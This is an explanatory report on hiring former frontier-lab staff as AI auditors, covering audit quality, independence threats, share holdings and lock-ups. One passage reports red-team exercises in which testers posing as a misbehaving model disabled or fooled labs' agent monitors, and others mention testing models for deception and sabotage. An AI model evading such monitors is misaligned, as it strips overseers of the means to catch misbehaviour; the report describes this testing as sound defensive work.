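# Hiring former frontier-lab staff as AI auditors: expertise versus independence

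## What do AI auditors do, and what makes one independent?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI auditor is a person or organisation outside a lab that checks the lab's safety claims, models or practices. The term includes both commercial assurance firms and research groups that test models but would not call the work auditing.

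Some AI auditors used to work at a frontier lab. They have knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but they may also own shares in the company, have agreed not to speak about it, or have old friends there. How to weigh their knowledge against these ties depends on what an audit has to establish and what makes an auditor independent, and the field hasn't settled either question.

### What auditors check

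*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, two activities that often share a name. Evaluation measures the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. The audits the paper proposes for frontier labs do both, and require deep access to information the labs do not publish.

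Most outside work so far has focused on the models themselves. Testers give a model tasks to learn whether it can do things like break into a computer network, and they look for tendencies such as deceiving users. Auditors can also examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and may rerun some of the lab's tests. METR, a nonprofit that develops methods for testing models, did this kind of work when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Audits can also cover the company's internal practices, such as who can hold back a release, what staff do after an incident, and how well the company guards the files that make up a model.

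In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues similarly divide the field into model, security and governance audits. After comparing nine regimes in other industries, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests. Private auditors under public oversight could handle security and governance audits, where other industries have established practices.

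### How testing a model differs from auditing a company

METR rejected the label "audit", which some people had applied to its tests of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The testers worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no right to share their findings outside the labs. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. The testers also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI, they could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version.

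Better access to the model would have fixed only part of this. A test can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A lab runs many models at once, so its public flagship may be under good control while an internal research version with wider permissions is not. The same model can become more dangerous after the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Strong security around the public product is little help if a thief can copy the model from the training cluster. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

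An audit of that kind involves a lot of talking to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none at all. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on access to several versions of a model and limited internal information. The next takes at least months and adds interviews across the company and records of past decisions. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The two higher levels were not yet feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. For now, then, an auditor takes much of the company's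 account on trust, so it matters who the auditor is.

In late 2026 these audits are still mostly voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Illinois, however, has become the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The first are due after 1 January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

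### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

The White House accord calls for independent assessments but does not define independence. Desai (2026) runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter entry requirements. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai calls the omission a critical gap, since two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour.

Accountants have worked on the problem for much longer, and their international code of ethics splits independence in two. Independence of mind means judging evidence without being swayed by ties to the audited company. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would make a reasonable and informed third party doubt the auditor's judgment, a test described in *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

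An auditor's state of mind may not match how independent he or she appears. A safety researcher who left a lab in anger, sold every share and now reads its reports with more suspicion than anyone else on the team may be in no danger of going easy on the lab, but a stranger would still have grounds for doubt. An academic with no ties to any lab may be so impressed by the company's engineers that he or she stops asking hard questions. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so rules mostly have to rely on appearances, such as what auditors own, where they have worked and who pays them.

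The code, which binds accountants, lists five threats to independence, and each has an obvious counterpart in AI. aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, accountancy study notes, defines the terms self-interest, self-review and advocacy.

- Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgment. A former insider who still owns shares in the lab stands to lose money if a harsh finding delays a profitable release.
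- Self-review is the threat that an auditor has to judge work he or she helped to produce. Suppose a researcher designed a lab's tests for dangerous biological knowledge, left, and now has to say whether those tests are adequate. Desai gives the version for firms, in which an evaluator helped to design the very controls under review.
- Advocacy is the threat that an auditor has promoted the company's position so far that objectivity suffers. A former policy employee who spent two years defending the lab's safety framework to legislators would be in this position when auditing that framework.
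- Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship makes an auditor too trusting. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Chiodo's objection, in Krywko's article, is that the evaluators get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks, and find that the staff have become "almost your friends".
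- Intimidation is the threat that pressure from the company deters the auditor. Desai imagines an evaluator who finds a serious cybersecurity weakness in a model, and a developer who disputes it and pushes to narrow the scope of the audit.

Of these threats, self-review and familiarity can come directly from having worked at the lab, while intimidation and much of self-interest can arise without that history. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators at the end of 2025 depended on the labs' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and an audit team with no former lab staff would face the same dependence.

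Safeguards can address some threats to independence. IFAC explains that the usual one is a review of the work by someone knowledgeable and impartial. No safeguard is enough for other threats, so the code forbids auditors to hold a financial interest in an audit client.

### Discovering a problem and reporting it

Independence is only worth having in an auditor who can find something. In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo put both requirements into one definition of audit quality, which Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count as one of the two most cited. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote the wording: quality is the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and also reports it. As a formula:

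quality = (chance of discovering a problem) × (chance of reporting it once found)

The literature review *External Audit Quality* ties the definition to competence and independence. Competence naturally corresponds to the discovery term, and independence to the reporting term. Because the terms multiply, an auditor who finds nothing or reports nothing scores zero, however high the other term is.

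In a hypothetical example, a former insider and an outsider each audit the same lab. The former insider knows where to look but sometimes lets problems go unreported.

| Auditor | Problems found | Share of those reported | Found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former insider | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Outsider | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |

The former insider exposes more problems than the outsider despite being much less willing to report them. The two are equal when 0.80 × *r* = 0.475, where *r* is the insider's reporting rate. This gives *r* = 0.594, or about 59%. An insider who kept quiet about two in every five discoveries would therefore still expose slightly more problems than the outsider.

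This result depends heavily on the 30-point gap in discovery. If the outsider's discovery rate rose from 50% to 60%, the outsider would win by 57% to 56%. The same arithmetic suggests that the outsider has more to gain from better discovery than from better reporting. Ten more points of discovery would add 9.5 points to the outsider's score, while perfect reporting would add only 2.5. For the insider, ten more points of reporting would add 8 points and ten more points of discovery would add 7.

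DeAngelo argued that an auditor's willingness to report a breach depends on its financial incentives. Future fees from a client give the auditor a reason to please that client, but an auditor caught cheating may lose all its other clients too. A firm with many clients therefore has more to lose and should be more independent. Simunic and Stein objected that this argument relied on auditing a given client getting cheaper with experience, which nobody had demonstrated. They also found the link between a firm's stake and its chance of discovering a breach "very vague". If DeAngelo was right about the incentive, though, it is a problem for AI auditing, because there are only a handful of labs to audit and losing one client would hurt an auditor a lot.

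### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every problem equally and ignores false alarms. In the invented example, the former insider finds 80 of 100 problems but withholds 24 of them, while the outsider withholds two or three. The insider is still the better choice if those 24 are trivial, but they could easily include the most serious problems if they are the ones that would most embarrass former colleagues.

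It also scores one auditor at a time, but teams usually carry out audits. Suppose the two auditors above work separately on the same audit and are both free to report. If the problems one misses or withholds are unrelated to those the other misses or withholds, together they will report about 77% of the problems (1 − 0.44 × 0.525). If the insider would have reported everything the outsider reports, they will report only 56%. A team of former insiders who all learned the same methods at the same lab could be close to the second case, however honest they are, because adding members does not help find problems that all of them miss.

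The example above does not account for public trust. It uses true rates of discovery and reporting, which no outsider can observe, whereas DeAngelo's phrase "market assessed" makes outsiders' beliefs part of the definition. A regulator who sees that the auditor spent five years at the lab may discount a favourable report, even a correct one. The former insider's 8.5-point lead would then be of little use to the people the audit is for. Independence in appearance therefore matters in practice, even when the auditor has independence of mind.

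The quality of an audit also depends on the organization being audited. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, define higher audit quality as "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which they say depends partly on the audited firm's own characteristics and reporting systems. A lab with poor records will be hard for anybody to audit. Stein and colleagues also treat an auditor's resources and access as separate from competence and independence. METR's early tests of GPT-4 illustrate the difference, because the testers lacked access to the final model, however skilled they were. Even in accounting, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) write in *The State of Audit Quality*, there is little agreement on what audit quality means. DeAngelo's formula is most useful for separating the question of whether an auditor will find a problem from the question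 of whether the auditor will report it.

### Three kinds of move between labs and auditors

People often speak of a revolving door between overseers and the organisations they oversee, and the phrase covers moves that create quite different problems.

The most obvious case is a person who leaves a lab and then audits it. Such an auditor has the most specific knowledge of the lab and the most direct ties to it. They may know which team writes the safety reports and which manager can overrule that team, but they may also have to judge the team's work or their own.

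A person who leaves one lab and audits a competitor has less inside knowledge of the audited lab than its own former staff, but also fewer conflicts of interest. General skill carries over, and the auditor mostly avoids reviewing their own work because they did not build the competitor's systems. Friendships may still matter, as staff move between labs. An auditor who holds stock in the old employer has a reason to be too hard on its rival rather than too lenient. The rival may also worry about showing its secrets to a person with friends at a competitor. If all the labs share a mistaken assumption, an auditor from any of them may share it as well.

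Moves from an auditor to a lab can compromise an audit before anyone changes jobs, because an evaluator who hopes for an offer has a reason to be gentle with the lab. After the move, the evaluator's former colleagues have to question someone they know, who also knows how they work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, fixed waits between the two roles, for moves in both directions. Studies of accountants who join their clients concern moves from auditor to client, so they are only indirectly relevant to an engineer who leaves a lab to audit it.

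## Why do AI auditors recruit from the labs, and what do the recruits know?

Former lab staff founded or help to run several organisations that audit frontier labs or design the audits. Nobody appears to have published a count of these staff. Staff lists seldom name previous employers, so most of those who can be traced are senior people with public biographies.

### Who has moved

Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, and also worked at OpenAI. There, according to her staff biography, METR's *Beth Barnes*, she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment (aims their developers did not intend) before release. METR now does similar work from outside the labs. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language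 model alignment team. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board, but he no longer has any affiliation with it, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

Not every former insider has built models. Tom Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI, where he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. METR's *Tom Cunningham* describes his current work on measuring what models can do, and his own CV gives the same history. Someone who spent years studying ChatGPT's users may not have learned how OpenAI trains a model or decides to release one.

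It is less clear whether Joe Benton joined METR. A copy of METR's staff page from 22 November 2026 lists him among its technical staff, but a copy from two days later does not. A researcher of the same name was on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to *Joe Benton*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Benton writes in *Research* that before that he spent time at the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute. If he did join METR, he has gone from an evaluator to a lab and back to an evaluator.

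The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before companies release them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's research director and then its chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2026 he announced he was leaving to start a nonprofit but planned to keep advising the institute. The institute advertises "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford" among more than 100 technical staff, without saying how many came from each.

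The institute's two most recent directors came from outside the labs. Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a government adviser and start-up founder, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Former lab staff can therefore greatly influence an evaluator's technical work without running the organisation.

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there. He then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits of frontier labs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI does not want to conduct audits itself. Brundage is slightly less definite in *The Launch of AVERI*, where he says that the institute is not trying to be "the auditors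 exactly" but has plans for pilot audits.

AVERI's launch announcement in January 2026 named Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, as an adviser. By June he was heading to OpenAI to lead a new team on policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). His move raises fewer problems than an evaluator's would, because an adviser to a think tank has no audit findings to soften.

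### The dispute over Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US government chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center, part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for evaluating frontier models. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). He had reportedly already given up his Anthropic stock.

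Accounts of what happened differ. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, also citing the *Post*, reports that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal battle with the administration after telling the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still in onboarding. An Associated Press report from November, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is closer to the *Post*'s version, reporting that the director "was hired and then fired within days".

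The officials' concern seems to have been the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. None of these accounts suggests that they feared Burns would go easy on the company or have to judge his own work. The episode therefore suggests that someone can lose the job because of a recent employer, even after the financial tie has ended. It is weak evidence about whether former insiders make good evaluators.

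Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator from the research nonprofit MITRE. He resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it still had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research. Its $10 million annual allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which probably makes it harder to compete with the labs for staff.

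### Why auditors want lab staff

The most obvious reason to recruit from the labs is that few other people can do the work. Auditing a lab takes a rare mix of technical and governance knowledge, Kahn notes, and the labs make lucrative offers to people who have it, so evaluators have to compete on pay. In its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR offers between $286,000 and $503,000, which is a lot for a nonprofit funded by donations.

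Some of the relevant experience is also hard to get outside the labs. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that some research goes most smoothly inside an AI company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. University researchers have rarely done this kind of work.

Recruits from labs can be useful quickly. Within days of Irving's arrival, officials wanted him to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, to make sure the technical details were right. Well-known recruits also attract others. When the UK government reported on the institute's early appointments, it named Irving, Leung and two academics, and invited researchers who wanted to work with such "experts" to apply.

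Evaluators also hire from outside the labs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions contractors who became full-time staff and researchers from top PhD programmes, but no recruits from labs. METR selects people largely through coding tests, sample work and a trial of about two days, which measure skill directly, regardless of where a candidate learned it. Brundage's audit "dream team" would combine an audit firm, a company that tests cybersecurity by attempting break-ins, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. He does not list former lab staff, although he hopes that AVERI will benefit from what he learned at OpenAI.

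### What former insiders know

Knowing how labs train models helps an auditor judge test results. A model's score depends partly on the instructions, tools and number of attempts that the tester gives it, and a poor set-up can miss abilities the model has. Researchers call the work of drawing out these abilities elicitation. If a model can break into a test network in one attempt out of ten, a tester who allows only one attempt has a 90% chance of missing the ability. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Someone who has done elicitation at a lab has a better idea of how hard to try before concluding that a model can't do something.

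Auditors can learn the general methods from published papers, but not a lab's latest ones. Interviews can fill some of the gaps if the auditor knows what to ask. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR needed to know how reliable the reasoning that models write out before they answer was. Training this reasoning to look good could make it a poor guide to what the model was doing. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. They also provided information about the models' architecture, from which METR concluded that their most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. An outsider could have asked for both the statement and the architectural information. Someone who had run such training might also have asked whether some other step could have had the same effect by accident.

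Internal tools and logs are harder to learn about from documents. A former employee may know which system records the actions of the lab's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), how long it keeps the records, and which teams' work it doesn't cover. Current staff can explain this in interviews, but an auditor who doesn't know a log exists may never ask for it.

The best substitute for lab experience is probably direct access. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find the same thing very hard. In a similar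 exercise at OpenAI, which METR's *Updates* lists under October 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. These exercises show that a few weeks of access can reveal a lot, but not whether lab experience helped, because METR's summaries don't give the testers' earlier employers.

Auditors also benefit from knowing who makes decisions at a lab. The person who formally approves a release may not be the one whose objection would stop it, and a former employee may remember who usually won such arguments. Auditors can get much of this knowledge from interviews instead, by asking several people about the same decision and comparing their answers with the records. Brundage's experience is partly of this kind. He told Kahn he learned at OpenAI that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts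 and that they "kind of write their own rules".

A former insider may know which claims in a safety document are usually weak. If a lab writes that it monitors its internal use of AI, someone who worked on the document might remember that the monitoring covered only some teams, or that the test behind another reassuring sentence was rushed in the week before launch. Published papers won't contain these details, and current staff have little reason to volunteer them.

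Outsiders can still find weak claims by testing them. Irving says this works best where developers agree on the details of a threat and have already deployed defences, as with safeguards against people using a model to make biological weapons. The AI Security Institute can then concentrate on breaking the defences. When it began research on keeping control of AI systems that might act against their users, no developer had defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate them, with one team defending and another attacking. Knowing how labs build their safety arguments is probably more useful in such cases, where an auditor has less to test.

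Outsiders may find it hardest to judge what a document leaves out. In its report, METR took into account "noteworthy absences of evidence", such as a lack of reported incidents. How much such an absence means depends on whether the lab would have recorded and disclosed an incident.

Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that a serious incident is as likely as not, and the lab reports none. If *d* is the chance that the lab would have disclosed an incident, the probability that one happened anyway is:

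(1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*)

If a lab reports no incident, the probability that one occurred falls from 50% to about 9% if the lab would disclose 90% of incidents, but only to 44% if it would disclose 20%. A former insider may have a fair idea of this disclosure rate, *d*, while an outsider reading the same report has to guess.

Interviews can help with omissions, but access to the unpublished material is better. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it saw examples that the company had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reviewers with access to the examples could draw that conclusion without having worked at Anthropic. Confidentiality duties can also limit how much a former insider may tell the rest of an audit team.

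### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

No study appears to have measured how long any of this knowledge stays useful. The estimates below are rough judgments based on how often the underlying facts are likely to change.

| Knowledge | How long it is likely to last | How well it transfers to another lab |
|---|---|---|
| Training and elicitation | Years for general skill, months for particular methods | Well for general skill, poorly for particular methods |
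| Tools and logs | Until the lab replaces or extends them | Poorly, beyond knowing what sort of records to request |
| Who takes decisions | Until the next reorganisation or senior departure | Poorly |
| Weak claims | One or two documents for specific claims, longer for habits of drafting | Partly, where labs make similar claims |
| Omissions | As long as the lab's recording and disclosure habits last | Partly |

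Specific facts about the labs can change quickly. When Irving joined the AI Security Institute, no developer had defences against its own models escaping control. By the time he announced his departure, about two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitors that checked for it. An engineer who left either company before it introduced them would have no first-hand knowledge of them. Brundage left OpenAI 20 months before it announced Ball's governance team, so his first-hand knowledge of how the company governs itself doesn't include that team.

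Even general skill in testing models needs updating. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In a job advert, METR described the measure as close to saturation, meaning the strongest models were nearing the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR was already working on a replacement.

For the same report, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could use many of the same tests on their models, but it needed each company to explain how it used agents internally and how it monitored them. A former OpenAI employee would probably have been well prepared to run the tests on Google's models, but would have had to ask about Google's monitoring like anyone else.

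A former insider's advantage in finding problems can fade until an outsider is the better choice. Suppose that the insider's 30-point advantage in the previous section's invented example halves every year, while the share of found problems that the insider reports stays at 70%. The outsider would then expose more problems than the insider after about nine months. After a year, the insider would find 65% of problems instead of 80% and expose 45.5%, compared with the outsider's 47.5%.

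The insider's reluctance to report may fade too. If the 25-point gap in reporting also halves in a year, the insider will report 82.5% of the problems found and expose almost 54%, well above the outsider's share. Making people wait before they audit a former employer could therefore make them better or worse auditors, depending on whether their knowledge or their attachment fades faster.

### Does the experience improve audits?

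Accounting researchers have studied a related question, although the best-known work concerns auditors who specialise in an industry, not auditors who used to work in it. In *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) gave auditors who specialised in banking or healthcare cases that contained planted errors. The auditors were better at catching errors in cases from their own industry, which supports the idea that industry knowledge helps with discovery. The experiment did not test whether auditors would report what they found to the public, because they had no real client to upset.

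Evidence from real audits is less encouraging. *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?* (Minutti-Meza, 2013) compared clients of similar size in the same industry and found no significant difference in audit quality between specialists (firms with a large share of an industry's audits) and other auditors. It also looked at companies that had to find a new auditor when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and again found no sign that specialists did better. Many earlier studies had found better financial reporting among specialists' clients, but Minutti-Meza suspected that the clients themselves explained the difference.

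Minutti-Meza concluded that the usual comparisons had trouble separating the effect of industry knowledge from differences between clients, not that the knowledge is useless. A firm's market share is also a crude measure of what the people on a particular audit know. Former lab staff have often done the work they are now checking, which is more direct experience than either study examined, so their advantage could be larger. They also have ties to the industry that a specialist who has always been an auditor may lack.

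In AI, no published study appears to compare former insiders with outsiders on the same audit. Comparing the findings of existing audits would have much the same problem as the accounting research. A lab that trusts its former employees might give them more access, and they would then find more problems even if they knew no more than other auditors. A lab with a lot to hide might prefer auditors who don't know where to look, which would also make the two groups' audits hard to compare.

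## What financial and legal ties remain after someone leaves a lab?

People who leave a frontier lab usually still own shares in it and have usually signed agreements about what they may say or do afterwards. The shares give them a reason to want the lab to do well, and the agreements may prevent them from reporting a problem they know about. Both ties can last for years, and former staff can't always end them when they want to.

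### How lab shares work for a leaver

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) in instalments over several years. Employees who leave normally keep what has vested and lose the rest. For years, OpenAI granted units that gave the holder a share of future profits instead of ordinary stock. Other companies grant options to buy shares at a fixed price, which employees may have only a few months to use after leaving. Someone who buys the shares when leaving can end up with more savings tied up in the lab than before.

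Stock in a private company has no public market, and the company can usually block a private sale. Staff mainly cash out through tender offers, in which the company or investors it has chosen buy their shares at a set price. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI completed at least eight such sales in five years, while Anthropic ran its first in May 2025. OpenAI's sales therefore came about every seven or eight months on average, so a short audit could begin and end between two of them.

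The company also decides who may sell and how much. OpenAI opened its autumn 2025 sale to current and former employees who had held their shares for more than two years and gave them until the end of September to opt in, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reported that OpenAI raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and that about 75 of the more than 600 sellers reached it. A former employee who missed the deadline may have had to wait until August 2026, when OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares, a deal described in CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

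Some people keep stock they could sell. In the 2025 sale, staff offered less stock than OpenAI had allowed, which Fortune (2025) suggested might show confidence in the company. An auditor's remaining stake is harder to excuse if they turned down a chance to sell it.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 18 November. Shareholders can now see a daily price and find a buyer, but most are still under lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set time after a listing.

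Under Anthropic's lock-up terms, current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers who aren't founders, could sell up to about 315 million shares in total on the first trading day. That was 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If the 10% limit applied evenly to each holder, a former employee with $2 million of locked-up stock could have sold $200,000 worth. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the next sale dates, which also apply to other holders.

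| Date | Further shares that may come out of lock-up |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |

Another 1.7 billion shares become free to sell shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, and the rest over the following year. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has yet to issue, so only about a tenth will be free by 2 February. A former Anthropic employee who starts auditing the company this winter will quite possibly still own stock when the audit ends. The staged dates also give such an auditor a financial interest in when findings are published, because a damaging one would cost them less if it came out after their next chance to sell.

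If a lab goes public, an auditor who still holds its shares may also have trouble selling them. US securities law forbids trading on important information that the public doesn't have, and a good audit produces such information. An auditor who finds a serious problem therefore can't sell before the report is published. The auditor has to sell before the audit or on a schedule set in advance, and a lock-up on share sales after the listing can prevent both.

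Former Google DeepMind staff are in a simpler position because they hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which is already publicly traded. In June 2026, OpenAI filed draft paperwork to go public, but its plans were still uncertain in August.

### What a stake could cost an auditor

If an auditor holds $2 million of a lab's stock, publishing a finding that cuts the stock's value by 5% would cost the auditor $100,000. That is 20% to 35% of a year's pay at the salaries METR advertised. Few employers would expect an auditor to give up that much pay for reporting a problem.

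Some stakes are far larger. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity after the listing (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each. A few very large holdings probably pull the average up, and people who left early or sold along the way will have less. But the same 5% fall would cost someone with an average holding $2.2 million, more than four years' pay at the top of METR's range.

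A 5% fall, however, is a lot for one audit to cause at a company this size. At the 20 November closing price of $88.30 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion, so a 5% fall would have erased $59 billion. A finding that lowered the price by 0.5% would cost the auditor in the example $10,000. Ordinary trading can easily cost the auditor more. Anthropic's shares fell 21% from their opening price in their first three days, which would have taken more than $400,000 off a $2 million holding. But the auditor can influence the wording of a finding, unlike ordinary trading losses.

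A small stake probably wouldn't sway many auditors, but it still damages independence in appearance. Outsiders who learn that an auditor owns shares can't easily tell how much $10,000 matters to that person, which depends on savings, debts and temperament. If small holdings were allowed, someone would have to judge this case by case, while anyone can understand a ban. The accountants' ban on direct holdings in a client therefore applies to holdings of any size, and it also covers the audit team's immediate families. AVERI has proposed a similar ban for lead auditors, who set an audit's scope and are responsible for its conclusions.

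Auditors who own shares in a lab are more credible when their findings are harsh, because they lose money by reporting them. But an audit is also supposed to reassure people when a lab has done well, and a favourable report from a shareholder won't reassure many of them.

### Stakes held through other companies

Even an auditor who has never worked at a lab may indirectly own a small part of one through an index fund. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Amazon put in $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. All three investors are among the largest holdings of ordinary index funds, which buy the shares of every company in a market index. The labs may join the indexes themselves once they are public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned new index-inclusion rules that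 investors would first see applied to SpaceX.

These stakes vary greatly in size. Suppose an auditor has $500,000 in savings, a large technology company makes up 5% of an index fund, and a stake in the lab makes up 5% of that company's value. The table shows how much a 5% fall in the lab's value would cost the auditor.

| Where the $500,000 is | Amount riding on the lab | Cost of a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
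| Index fund | $1,250 | $62.50 |
| Shares in the technology company | $25,000 | $1,250 |
| Fund with 18% of its assets in the lab | $90,000 | $4,500 |
| Shares in the lab | $500,000 | $25,000 |

capefearadvisors found a real fund with about 18% of its assets in Anthropic, the share used in the third row. An auditor could own such a fund without thinking of it as lab stock, so a form that covers only shares in the lab would miss it.

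The accountants' code bans an indirect interest only when it is material, meaning large enough to matter. That rule seems sensible for AI auditors too, since banning index funds would exclude almost everybody with a pension to remove an incentive worth a few dollars. But Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, so Alphabet shares are a direct stake in any audit of that lab, however they would be classed in an audit of Anthropic.

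### Selling, giving away or disclosing a stake

Former insiders can get rid of their shares, as Collin Burns reportedly did before his brief government job. Selling at market price before the audit starts is the cleanest solution because it ends the financial incentive, although it may bring a large tax bill. US law lets some federal officials postpone the tax when they sell to avoid a conflict of interest, but not staff at a private evaluator.

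Auditors who can't sell their lab stock have weaker options. One is a blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are. But if only locked-up lab stock went in, the owner knows what the trust holds until the trustee can sell it. Another is a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donors give up ownership but recommend where the money goes. Particle.news reported that many OpenAI staff moved shares into these funds. An auditor who did this would no longer gain personally when the lab did well, but causes the auditor cares about might still benefit.

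Disclosure is the easiest option, but it doesn't remove the incentive and may even backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A safety audit is very different from estimating coins, and audit reports have more expert readers, but the result is still a reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for selling equity.

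### What confidentiality allows an auditor to say

Lab employees promise to keep the lab's confidential information secret, and the promise normally continues after they leave. Trade-secret law separately requires them to protect information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as an unpublished training method. Former employees may still use the general skills they learned at the lab, including how to test models well, but they may not pass on a particular method that the lab invented.

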